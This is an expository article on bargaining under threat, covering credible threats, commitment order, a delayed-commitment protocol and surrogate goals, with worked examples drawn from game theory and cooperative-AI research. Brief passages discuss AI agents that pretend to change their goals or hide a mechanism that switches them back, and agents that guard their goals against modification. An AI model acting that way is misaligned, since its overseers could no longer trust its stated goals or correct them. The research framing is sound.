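# The order of commitments and self-modifications in bargaining under threat

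## Threats, commitments and self-modifications

Bargaining theory studies how agents agree on a division when more for one means less for another. They may bargain through offers or threats. An agent that expects threats can prepare by committing to refuse them, changing what it cares about, or both. The order of these steps, and whether the agent takes them separately or together, may affect what a rational opponent infers and does.

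The economist Thomas Schelling laid much of the groundwork in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which describes tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Later work comes largely from researchers who study artificial agents. A program might be able to rewrite its own goals and show others the result, which people can hardly do.

### A threat and its parts

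A threat is a declared intention to harm another agent, at some loss to oneself, unless that agent meets a demand. The agent who makes the threat is the threatener, and the agent who receives it is the target. The target concedes if it meets the demand. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the harm, the outcome is an executed threat.

A threat differs from a warning in that carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A shop that says it will cut its prices if its rival does may only be reporting what it would want to do anyway. Schelling sets such cases aside as merely communicating one's incentives, and turns to acts that the threatener would have no incentive to perform, such as ramming a car that fails to yield or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour.

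In one example, Bob demands 4 units from another agent, Alice, and threatens to harm her if she refuses. If he carried out the threat, Alice would lose 10 units and Bob would lose 1.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice concedes | −4 | +4 |
| Alice refuses, Bob does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Alice refuses, Bob executes the threat | −10 | −1 |

It looks as if Alice should pay, since 4 is less than 10. That comparison assumes that Bob would really do it.

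### Why a bare threat fails

Game theorists test such assumptions by backward induction. They start at the last decision, work out what the agent would choose there, and then move to the decision before it, treating the later choice as known. Bob decides last, after Alice has refused. He can no longer get the 4 units, and he would lose 1 by executing the threat and nothing by walking away, so he walks away. One step earlier, Alice foresees this and refuses, because she will lose nothing by refusing. Bob can foresee her refusal when he decides whether to make the threat, so he gains nothing by making it.

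A more severe threat would not help Bob. Even if carrying it out lowered Alice's payoff by 1,000, he would still be choosing between payoffs of −1 and 0 after she refused.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) apply the same reasoning to an artificial agent that threatens to punish another player unless she acts nicely. Once she has acted meanly, punishing her only uses up the agent's resources. She knows this, so the threat does not influence her. They call a threat or promise non-credible when the agent will have no interest in carrying it out when the time comes. Promises fail in the same way, because an agent that has already received the nice treatment gains nothing by giving the reward.

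### Commitment and credibility

Bob's difficulty is that he can still back out. A commitment is a step that removes this freedom by binding an agent's later choices, so that the agent will act as announced even when it would then prefer not to.

Schelling illustrates commitment with a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 although it is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely says he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose instead that he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He now has good reason to refuse any price above $16,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract.

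Bob can do the same. He deposits 2 units with a third party, who keeps them if Alice refuses and Bob then fails to execute the threat. If Alice refused, Bob would now lose 1 by executing the threat and 2 by walking away, so he would execute it. Alice expects this, so she concedes and loses 4 rather than refusing and losing 10. Bob gets his deposit back without having to carry out the threat. A threatener may therefore want to be bound to a threat even if he does not want to carry it out.

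Bob commits to doing harm if Alice refuses and leaving her alone if she pays. This is a conditional commitment, one whose content depends on what the other agent does or has committed to. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) defines commitments as limitations of one's own set of actions and uses a small game to show why a threatener needs conditional ones. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first in each cell.

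| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Whatever the row player does, the column player gets more by choosing left. The row player expects this and chooses top, so each gets 2. The column player would get 3 from bottom and left, and could try to bring that about by threatening to answer top with right. Without a commitment, this threat fails just as Bob's does, because once the row player has chosen top, right gives the column player 0 and left gives 2. If the column player can commit beforehand to answering top with right and bottom with left, the row player gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom. The row player therefore chooses bottom, and the column player gets 3. An unconditional commitment to either left or right would not achieve this.

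A commitment works only if it is hard to undo and the other side can see it. Schelling points out that in the house example, the seller could look for the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Alice could try the same with whoever holds Bob's deposit. Threateners therefore seek commitments that are harder to undo. Some stake their reputation on following through. Others hand the matter to an agent with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident.

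A threat's credibility is the degree to which the target has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. It depends on what the target knows as well as on what the threatener has done. For example, a commitment that Alice never hears about binds Bob but does not affect her decision.

### Changing goals as a way of binding oneself

Backward induction is only as reliable as its payoffs, and people care about more than material gain. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) studies a game in which the first player either shares, keeping 7 and leaving 13 for the second player, or grabs. After a grab, the second player either accepts, which gives him 3 and the first player 17, or punishes, which leaves both with nothing. If he cares only about money, he accepts, so a threat to punish is empty.

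Their model adds anger. The second player's frustration is the gap between what he expected and the best he can still get. From his own payoff he subtracts the other player's gain, multiplied by his frustration and by a number θ that measures his temper. If he expected 13 and can now get at most 3, while the other player gets 17, his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him, and punishing is worth 0. He punishes once θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018, so quite a mild temper is enough. In their laboratory experiment, threats sent as messages changed what the players expected, raised the rate of costly punishment and deterred the other side from grabbing. Human threats can thus be credible without a deposit or contract, because anger changes what the threatener wants at the moment of decision.

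A self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own goals or decision procedure, or to those of the successor that will act for it. An agent that could choose its own temper would sometimes have a reason to do so. Miller and colleagues quote a 2008 suggestion by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that an artificial agent might add to its goals a term that favours revenge, even when revenge leaves the agent worse off, and then reveal the change to an opponent to deter an attack.

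How closely goals and commitments are related becomes clear in a formal model by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step their agent does two things at once. It acts on the world, and it selects what will govern its next step. In one version it selects a policy, meaning a complete rule that assigns an action to every possible history. In the other it selects a utility function, a numerical statement of its goals, and then acts as those goals require. The second version looks more restricted, but for any policy π one can write down the utility function

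u(history, latest action) = 1 if the latest action is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent with this utility function does best by following π exactly. An agent can therefore make any change to its future behavior by rewriting its goals that it could make by rewriting its rule.

Alice can therefore become someone who refuses in two ways. She can bind herself directly, by handing her affairs to a program that never concedes. Or she can give herself a dislike of conceding to threats, worth 7 units, say. Conceding then loses her 4 + 7 = 11 units under her new goals, more than the 10 she would lose if Bob carried out his threat, so she refuses even when she is sure that he will. Miller and colleagues describe such a dislike as a defence against blackmail, and say it is not easy to specify. A barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 also makes a demand and attaches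 a consequence to refusal, and an agent that could never give in to such demands would be unable to trade.

Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent will usually guard its goals against change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that foresee the effects of self-modification and judge the future by their current goals. Their proof assumes that the world's response to the agent does not depend on how the agent has modified itself. This assumption can fail in bargaining, where Bob may inspect Alice's goals before he decides whether to threaten her. A change to her goals that would be foolish if Bob couldn't see it can then benefit her.

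As an exception, Bostrom allows that an agent might make honouring its past commitments a final goal, and let others verify the change, to win deals that nobody would otherwise offer it. The change is worthwhile if it leaves the agent better off by the goals it had before. Miller and colleagues add that this normally happens only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its goals. Observers will also be suspicious and look for evidence that is hard to fake, because an agent gains most by pretending to change, or by changing and hiding a mechanism that later switches it back.

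### How executed threats come about

If Alice knew for certain that Bob had bound himself, and she was still free to choose, she would pay. Bob would not bind himself if he knew for certain that Alice would refuse, because the threat could only lower his payoff by 1. Threats are therefore carried out only when at least one side has misjudged what the other is bound to do.

Let q be the probability that a refusal leads to execution. Alice cannot see whether Bob has bound himself, so q stands for her estimate. Conceding costs her 4 for certain. Refusing costs her 10 with probability q and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of 10q. She does better to refuse when

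10q < 4, that is, when q < 0.4.

She should refuse at q = 0.3, where she would lose 3 on average by refusing, and pay at q = 0.6, where she would lose 6.

If Bob binds himself, he gains 4 if Alice concedes and loses 1 if she refuses. If she concedes with probability p, his expected gain is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, so he also has a threshold, and binding himself is worthwhile when p is above 0.2. Suppose Bob thinks Alice is as likely to concede as not, and binds himself. Alice thinks threats of this kind are mostly bluff, so she puts q at 0.3 and refuses. Both acted sensibly given their beliefs, but Alice loses 10 and Bob loses 1, whereas a concession would only have moved 4 units from Alice to Bob.

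Incompatible demands are harder to escape when both sides have committed to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If verifying each other's actions takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's, and the demands cannot both be met.

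Schelling observes that once a threat has failed to deter, the threatener and the target share an interest in undoing the commitment before the harm takes place. This shared interest does not help much. They disagree about how to undo the commitment, since different ways out favour different sides, and they may not undo it at all.

### What Alice can do beforehand

Alice therefore has reason to prepare before Bob makes his demand. Schelling lists several defences for someone in her position: committing herself first, sharing the risk with others, changing her incentives so that the threat no longer works, or making herself impossible to reach. He insists that obstinacy helps before the threatener has committed himself, but is of no use once a threat arrives that nobody can withdraw.

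Two of these defences matter here. Alice can bind herself to refuse, which works best if she commits before Bob does. She can also change her goals, either by coming to dislike conceding or by adopting a surrogate goal, a new and otherwise unimportant goal meant to draw Bob's threats away from what she originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

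The Center on Long-Term Risk holds that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. It is not obvious why the order should matter. Alice can commit to refusing Bob's threats, change her goals, or do both, in either order or at once. If she does both, she may end up the same whichever she did first, with the same goals, the same commitments and the same response to any given threat. Bob's gains and losses depend on that response, so how she came to it should not matter to him.

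## Committing first, second or at the same time

Alice and Bob can both make commitments, and the outcome depends heavily on who commits first. If Alice visibly commits to refusing before Bob commits to his threat, he leaves her alone. If Bob commits first, she pays. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, Bob carries out his threat and both lose.

### Binding oneself first

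Schelling isolates the effect by imagining a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Once a buyer has said "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only take the offer or lose the sale, and he would rather sell. If each knows the worst price the other would accept, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which rests on the fact that the people in an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the last chance to avoid a crash to the other driver, who has to yield if he realises what has happened.

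To gain this advantage, a bargainer must get the other side to see and believe the commitment before it makes its own. Schelling illustrates this by having the same people bargain by letter. The oath binds as soon as the writer signs, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign for $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. The sale then fails, although both would have preferred one at any price in between. An agent who cannot receive letters has an advantage if the other side knows it, because no message can deter him and only the other side's restraint can prevent a stalemate.

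A target can also move first by doing what the threatener wants to prevent. If a police officer writes a car's number on a numbered ticket that nobody can erase before speaking to the driver, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening the officer. If the target cannot finish the act in time, Schelling suggests hastening an early stage that commits the target to finishing. A threatener who commits to the threat after that only makes the harm certain.

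### A fixed order of commitments

Harrenstein and colleagues ask whether it is always better to commit early. They take the order in which players commit as given, without trying to explain it, and assume that players cannot break their commitments. Each player commits to what he will do in every circumstance, so he can make his action depend on the actions of those who commit after him.

Their central concept is an extortion. This is a set of commitments, one for each player, in which every player has chosen the best commitment available given those made earlier. Suppose that player 1 commits first, to f, and player 2 then commits to g. The pair (f, g) is an extortion if it meets two conditions:

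1. g gives player 2 the highest payoff possible against f.
2. Player 1 could not get more from any other commitment f′, given that player 2 would choose a best reply to f′.

The small game that showed why threats have to be conditional also shows why order matters. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If the column player commits first, the threat described earlier leads to bottom and left.

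Now suppose the row player commits first. His favourite cell is bottom and right, where he gets 3 and the column player gets 1. To reach it, he would have to promise to answer right with bottom, and to answer left in a way that gives the column player no more than 1. He can't do the second, because left gives the column player 2 if he plays top and 3 if he plays bottom. He therefore aims for his next-best cell, top and left, where each player gets 2. He commits to playing top whatever happens, and the column player chooses left because right would give 0. Committing first rather than second therefore raises the row player's payoff from 1 to 2 and the column player's from 2 to 3.

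Harrenstein and colleagues prove that with two players and conditional commitments, committing first never hurts. Suppose a player can reach some outcome by committing second. If he commits first instead, he can promise to do his part in that outcome and threaten the worst available punishment if the opponent does anything but hers. This could fail only if the opponent had an action she preferred to that outcome, whatever the punishment. But then she would have committed to that action when she went first, and the outcome would never have come about.

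The effect of order depends on the type of commitment. A player who must commit unconditionally to one move in rock-paper-scissors loses by going first, but one who can commit to "paper against rock, scissors against paper, rock against scissors" always wins. If players can commit to choosing at random with fixed probabilities, order makes no difference in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the small game above, the column player can get 2.5 by committing first to play left with probability 3/4, compared with 2 from an unconditional commitment to one column and 3 from a threat.

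The result also does not extend to three players. Harrenstein and colleagues describe a game in which two players with identical preferences face a third. Only one of the allies can punish the opponent severely. If the weaker ally commits first, the opponent can secure her favourite outcome, and the allies get 1 each. They get 2 each if the stronger ally commits first and the weaker one last. An agent with weak threats can therefore gain by letting someone else commit first.

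If players don't commit in a set order, their conditional commitments may not determine an outcome. Suppose that in the small game the row player commits to answering left with top and right with bottom, while the column player commits to answering top with right and bottom with left. In each of the four cells, one of them would break a commitment. Harrenstein and colleagues fix an order to rule this out, but real bargainers may commit at the same time.

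### Why rational bargainers clash

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) explains why two sides may fail to avoid a clash that both can foresee. The bargainers in its model make their demands before they know how much they will lose by backing down.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a simplified version. Two agents divide a pie of size 1 and announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to no more than 1, each agent gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each agent privately learns its own cost of backing down. With probability q, this cost is more than the whole pie, so the agent is stuck with its demand. Otherwise the cost is zero. Each agent then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both back down, each gets what the other's demand leaves plus half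 the remainder, and if both stick, neither gets anything.

Let q be 0.2 and suppose that both plan to ask for half. Alice considers asking for 0.6 instead. An agent that is free to give way does better by giving way at these demands, which leads to four cases.

| Who can back down | Probability | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Only Bob | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Only Alice | 0.16 | 0.50 |
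| Neither | 0.04 | 0 |

Alice's average share is 0.528, so she gains by raising her demand, even though she now risks losing everything. Bob can reason in the same way. In Dutta's version, the two can settle at demands of z each, where z leaves a free agent indifferent between giving way and sticking:

q(1 − z) + (1 − q) × ½ = (1 − q)z, which gives z = (1 + q)/2.

When each side's probability of being stuck with its demand, q, is 0.2, each demands 0.6. The talks break down if both are stuck, which happens with probability q², or 4 per cent. Each side gets 0.48 on average, less than the 0.5 both could have had by demanding half. When q is 0.9, each demands 0.95 and the talks break down 81 per cent of the time. Dutta also shows that if q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown.

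A fair compromise can fail even without hidden costs. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) study negotiators who know everything about each other and can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. If Bob has committed to an even split, Alice can get her half without paying for a commitment of her own. But if she doesn't commit, Bob would rather commit to taking everything.

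Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a pie worth 1, and each either commits to claiming all of it or waits. Committing reduces an agent's payoff by 0.01. If both wait, they split the pie evenly, and if both commit, neither gets any. In equilibrium, either one commits and takes the whole pie while the other waits, or each commits with some probability. If Bob commits with probability m, Alice gets an average of (1 − m) − 0.01 by committing and (1 − m)/2 by waiting. These are equal when m is 0.98. If both commit with this probability, they clash about 96 per cent of the time and each gets an average of 0.01, so the option to commit at a small loss can destroy almost all of the pie's value.

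A small chance that commitments will fail can do harm by removing the outcome in which one side gives way. In a later version of the model by the same economists, each attempt to commit succeeds only with a fixed probability, and Dutta reports that both sides then demand everything. Suppose that Bob claims the whole pie and his attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. If Alice waits, she gets half the pie when he fails, or 0.05 on average. If she also claims everything, with the same chance of success, she gets the whole pie when only her attempt succeeds and half when both fail. This gives her an average of 0.095, or 0.085 after subtracting the 0.01 cost of trying, so she does better to try. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so both try, and they clash 81 per cent of the time. If Bob's commitment were certain to hold, Alice would get nothing either way, so she would do better to wait and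 save the cost.

The risk falls when backing down is possible and its cost depends less on luck. Dutta considers costs that can take any value over a range and that both sides learn almost exactly before they decide whether to give way. A high demand is then self-defeating, because it leaves the other side so little that the other side is more likely to hold firm. If both face the same cost, the side that asked for clearly more gives way. Each side therefore wants to ask for less than the other, and the clash disappears. Commitments that wear off over time lead to delay. In the model in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the two sides start with incompatible demands and agree once one of the commitments lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse sooner.

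People in the laboratory do much better than the bleaker models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros, with one person making a final offer and the other accepting or refusing it. In one version, both could first commit irrevocably and simultaneously to a minimum share. Their preferred theory predicts that only the responder will commit, demanding 10 euros. Instead, both sides mostly committed to about half, and the pairs lost almost no money in the late rounds. The researchers find that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit this pattern. An agent without these attitudes would have less reason to settle on half.

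### Two agents that each lock in 60 per cent

The two AIs face the same problem when each can lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify the other's move. Suppose they would split the resource evenly if neither locked in a demand. If only one did, the other would accept the remaining 40 per cent, and if both did, the clash would destroy the resource. Alice's share is listed first.

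| | Bob locks in 60 | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice locks in 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| Alice waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Let b be the probability that Bob locks in his demand before Alice can find out. She gets 60(1 − b) on average by locking in her own demand and 40b + 50(1 − b) by waiting, so locking in is better if b is below 0.2. If each locks in with a probability of exactly 0.2, neither can do better by changing strategy. They then clash 4 per cent of the time, and each gets 48 per cent on average. The simplified version of Crawford's model gives the same figures, although in that model an agent becomes stuck by bad luck rather than by choice.

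If verification were instant, the slower agent would see the other's demand and settle for 40. With a delay, the risk depends on how close together the two act. Suppose that each locks in a demand at a random moment over a period of length T, and that verification takes time d. The probability that they act too close together for the later one to know about the earlier one is

1 − (1 − d/T)².

Suppose two parties each commit at a random time within a ten-day period, and verifying a commitment takes one day. The chance that both commit before either can verify the other's commitment is 19 per cent. But both have a reason to act early, because each wants to be first. If both choose random times within the first two days instead, the chance rises to 75 per cent, so rushing makes it less likely that either will gain the advantage of going first.

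### A promise to back down

An obvious remedy is for Alice to commit to demanding 60 unless she verifies that Bob has made an incompatible commitment, in which case she will accept 40. This is better than waiting, because she would still get 60 from an opponent who has not committed. If Bob does the same, both withdraw their demands and split the resource evenly.

DiGiovanni replies in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that each agent may expect the other to exploit such a promise. If Bob knows that Alice will back down, he can lock in 60 unconditionally and be sure of getting it, whereas he gets only 50 if he makes the same promise. The payoffs match the table above, with the promise to back down replacing waiting, so each agent again has a reason to lock in an unconditional demand whenever it thinks the chance of the other doing so is below 0.2. The promise prevents a clash only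 if at least one side makes it, and each would prefer the other to make it.

Alice could make matters worse by promising to accept whatever Bob left her, because he could then demand 90 and leave her 10. She can limit the damage by setting a minimum, but if Bob's demand would leave her less than that, she is back to an unconditional commitment that may clash with his. Renegotiation programs are meant to avoid this problem by falling back only on outcomes that do not reward the opponent for demanding more.

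### A compulsory delay

Another remedy is to delay when commitments become binding. Under a proposed protocol called Boomerang, agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. An agent can withdraw its commitment during a fixed period, after which the commitment becomes binding. This gives both sides time to discover that their demands clash, if the period is longer than verification takes.

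Suppose Alice registers a demand for 60 and Bob, who has not yet seen hers, registers the same demand a second later. Before the waiting period ends, each submits an encrypted final decision, so that the other cannot read it but can later check that it has not changed. Because Bob's commitment becomes binding after Alice's, only Bob may make his decision depend on the other's.

Bob can decide to keep his demand if Alice withdraws hers and to withdraw it if she keeps hers. He then gets 60 if she withdraws and 40 if she doesn't. If he instead decides to keep his demand regardless, he still gets 60 if she withdraws but gets 0 if she doesn't. The conditional decision is therefore never worse for him and may be much better. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her demand and gets 60, while Bob gets 40. The record of who came first settles who should give way, which neither agent could settle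 alone.

This reasoning would fail if Bob could prove to Alice, before her deadline, that he would keep his demand whatever she did. She would then withdraw, because 40 is better than nothing. The protocol therefore allows anyone who learns a decision early to cancel the commitment it concerns. If Bob showed Alice his decision, she could cancel his demand and keep her own.

Several of the other rules are meant to prevent new races. If agents could shorten the waiting period, each would rush to do so, and the protocol would achieve nothing. Agents might also have to wait before submitting a final decision, because submitting one very early could become a way to signal that they don't intend to withdraw. Another rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if both sides agree, so that they can replace a hasty result with something better for both. But Alice could then keep rejecting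 Bob's offers until just before the deadline, hoping for a larger share, and they might run out of time.

Both agents still have a reason to hurry at the start, because being first on the record is worth 20 percentage points in this example. The protocol is meant to make speed irrelevant after that and to make a tie for first survivable.

The protocol also works only if agents cannot easily commit outside it. Bob could announce that he will never withdraw and pay a trusted intermediary to submit that decision without revealing the encrypted message. He might also hold firm, even when this harms him badly, so that future opponents give way even if they registered first. Agents that already have a faster or more ruthless way to commit would lose by joining, so such a protocol would be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will have that advantage.

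## How a surrogate goal redirects threats

A commitment to refuse protects Alice by removing Bob's gain from threatening her. A surrogate goal leaves his gain almost intact but changes what he harms if she refuses. Alice may still lose resources to him, but an executed threat no longer harms what she originally cared about.

Tobias Baumann gave surrogate goals their name in his 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter, hoping Bob will threaten to make one instead. Baumann thinks advanced AI systems are more likely than people to use this method, though he wonders whether the anger some people feel when a flag or holy book is burned works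 a little like a surrogate goal for the success of a country or religion.

### The platinum sphere in numbers

In the running example, Bob demands 4 units and can harm Alice by 10, but he loses 1 himself if he does. Suppose Alice adopts the sphere goal with a weight of 10.1, so that by her new goals a sphere is slightly worse than the original harm, and that Bob would lose 0.95 by making a sphere.

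| Outcome | Alice, by her original goals | Alice, by her new goals | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice concedes | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| Alice refuses, Bob does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice refuses, Bob does the original harm | −10 | −10 | −1 |
| Alice refuses, Bob makes the sphere | 0 | −10.1 | −0.95 |

The threat moves to the new target as follows:

1. Alice adopts the surrogate goal and keeps her original goals alongside it.
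2. Bob learns of the change and believes it.
3. Bob compares the two threats. Either one brings him 4 if Alice concedes, but the sphere costs him 0.05 less if she refuses, so he threatens to make the sphere.
4. Alice concedes about as often as before, because she now dislikes the sphere about as much as the original harm.
5. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the world contains one more platinum sphere, and nothing she originally valued has suffered.

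Alice's decision barely changes. Before, she refused when 10q < 4, where q is the probability that Bob would carry out the threat. Now she refuses when 10.1q < 4, so her threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.396. Her choice changes only if her estimate of q is between these thresholds. In that case she gives up 4, whereas she would have lost just under 4 on average by refusing under the original threat.

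If Bob is bound to his threat and Alice concedes half the time, the surrogate goal cuts her average loss, measured by her original goals, from 7 to 2 and raises his average gain from 1.5 to 1.525. A surrogate goal can therefore be approximately a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves both sides at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

In a similar example from Clifton's (2020) *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the threatener gains 5 if the target concedes to either threat. If the target refuses and he carries out the threat, he loses 2 by harming the true goal or 1.9 by harming the surrogate. As long as the target responds to both threats in the same way, threatening the surrogate is never worse for him and sometimes better, so he has no reason to threaten the true goal.

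### Conceding as often as before

DiGiovanni calls this condition concession equivalence. A target meets it if, for any demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. The definition includes a cost ratio, α, because one threat may cost the threatener more than the other. In the example, α is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The condition concerns only how the target responds to threats, so Alice could also meet it by committing to act as if she cared about spheres whenever someone threatened her with one.

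If α is exactly 1, Bob has no reason to switch. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. The owner's agent cares as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Both threats cost the rival the same and are equally likely to work, so the rival might still choose the advertisements. A slight discount on the harmless threat would give the rival a reason to choose it instead.

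A small discount can make up for only a small difference in Alice's response. Suppose she concedes to threats against her original goal half the time. Bob then gains 1.5 on average by making them, and threatening the sphere is better for him only if she concedes to that threat more than 49.5 per cent of the time. If she takes the sphere a little less seriously because she remembers that it is harmless, he goes back to threatening her original goal.

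Bob's doubt has the same effect. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the surrogate goal is fake and that Alice would then ignore the sphere. He expects her to concede to the sphere threat 45 per cent of the time, and will switch to it only if making a sphere lowers his payoff by less than about 0.55. DiGiovanni notes that a higher α can compensate a threatener for this risk, but in this example the compensation is no longer enough once Bob puts the chance of a fake at 25 per cent. At that point, even if making a sphere didn't lower his payoff at all, the sphere threat would be no better for him than the original one.

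Conceding too readily to sphere threats can also hurt Alice. Suppose she would concede to an original threat only 15 per cent of the time. Threatening her is worthwhile for Bob only if she would concede at least 20 per cent of the time, so he leaves her alone. But if she would concede to a sphere threat 30 per cent of the time, he can gain about 0.54 on average by making one. She then loses 1.2 on average to a threat he would not otherwise have made.

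### Keeping threats equally attractive

Baumann calls a change "threatener-neutral" if it makes threatening the target neither more nor less attractive. Concession equivalence helps achieve this, but the attractiveness of a threat also depends on the resources it takes and how other people react. For example, death threats are illegal, but threats involving platinum spheres may not be. A surrogate goal could then make Alice easier to extort even if she conceded as often as before. Baumann calls such a change "threatener-friendly", and one that makes threats less attractive "threatener-hostile".

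A hostile change would bring Alice fewer threats, which gives her a reason to prefer it, but Baumann worries that threateners would punish her for it to discourage others from doing the same. They would aim the punishment at her original goals, because only those goals can deter her while she is still considering the change. He doesn't consider this argument decisive, and allows that some hostile measures might be valuable.

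*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a related reason not to assume that others will make the best of whatever one has committed to. Its example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. By backward induction, the second player should accept even a tiny share, yet people often settle on an equal split. Someone may already be committed to retaliating against unfair treatment, through temperament or to protect a reputation, but would have no such reason to resist a change that left them no worse off.

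Neutrality is hard to maintain because the cost of carrying out one threat can change without the other's changing. Better mining might make platinum spheres cheaper, or demand for platinum elsewhere might make them more expensive. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten under the same conditions as the original goal, or a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for the circumstances. In the advertising example, burning the money automatically costs the rival the same as spending it.

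The surrogate also has to be separate from the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, Bob could attack both goals at once with a death threat. He might also threaten her life and the sphere together to put more pressure on her, and giving the sphere more weight would not reliably stop him. Baumann proposes making the badness of the sphere grow with its size, so that a threatener who wants higher stakes can threaten a bigger sphere.

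Other people's goals complicate the choice further. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate. Bob may then prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her. If they all share one surrogate, a person who cares only slightly about Alice may start making concessions to stop threats that would never have affected them before. Baumann proposes that similar goals should have similar surrogates and different goals should have different ones, but agents would have to coordinate on this scheme, and some might gain by departing from it.

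### When Alice does not know Bob's costs

Alice usually won't know exactly how much Bob would lose by making each threat. Bob may have a better idea than she does of how third parties would react, or of what a threat would do to his reputation. If she did know, she could make his loss from the surrogate threat slightly smaller and give up almost nothing.

The model by Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, starts with a demand for R units. The target loses T if the threatener carries out the threat, and the threatener then receives θ, a payoff that only he knows. If θ is at least zero, he wants to follow through. The target concedes when

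R < P(θ ≥ 0) · T,

which is Alice's earlier rule, with P(θ ≥ 0) in place of q.

With a surrogate goal, the threatener has two such payoffs, θO for harming the original goal and θS for harming the surrogate. He threatens the surrogate when θS > θO. If p is the probability that he carries out a threat, the target's expected gain from adopting the surrogate goal is

p · T · P(θS > θO).

The cost is a weaker bargaining position. Baumann estimates it with the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Let C be what the threatener loses by following through, and let α now stand for how credible the threat is, from 0 to 1, rather than for DiGiovanni's cost ratio. Without a deal, the target expects −αT and the threatener −αC. The product of their gains from a payment of R is

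(αT − R)(αC + R), which is largest when R = α(T − C)/2.

Lowering the threatener's cost by one unit therefore raises the payment by α/2. With a fully credible threat, T = 10 and C = 1, the payment is 4.5. If the surrogate threat costs 0.95, the payment rises to 4.525. When the costs are uncertain, the expected loss is α/2 times the average of θS − θO, with negative differences counted as zero.

Baumann considers a case where both payoffs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for the original goal and μ for the surrogate, so a higher μ makes the surrogate more threatener-friendly. The values in the table come from his formulas with T = 10, p = 0.1 and α = 0.3.

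| μ | Chance that Bob threatens the surrogate | Expected gain | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

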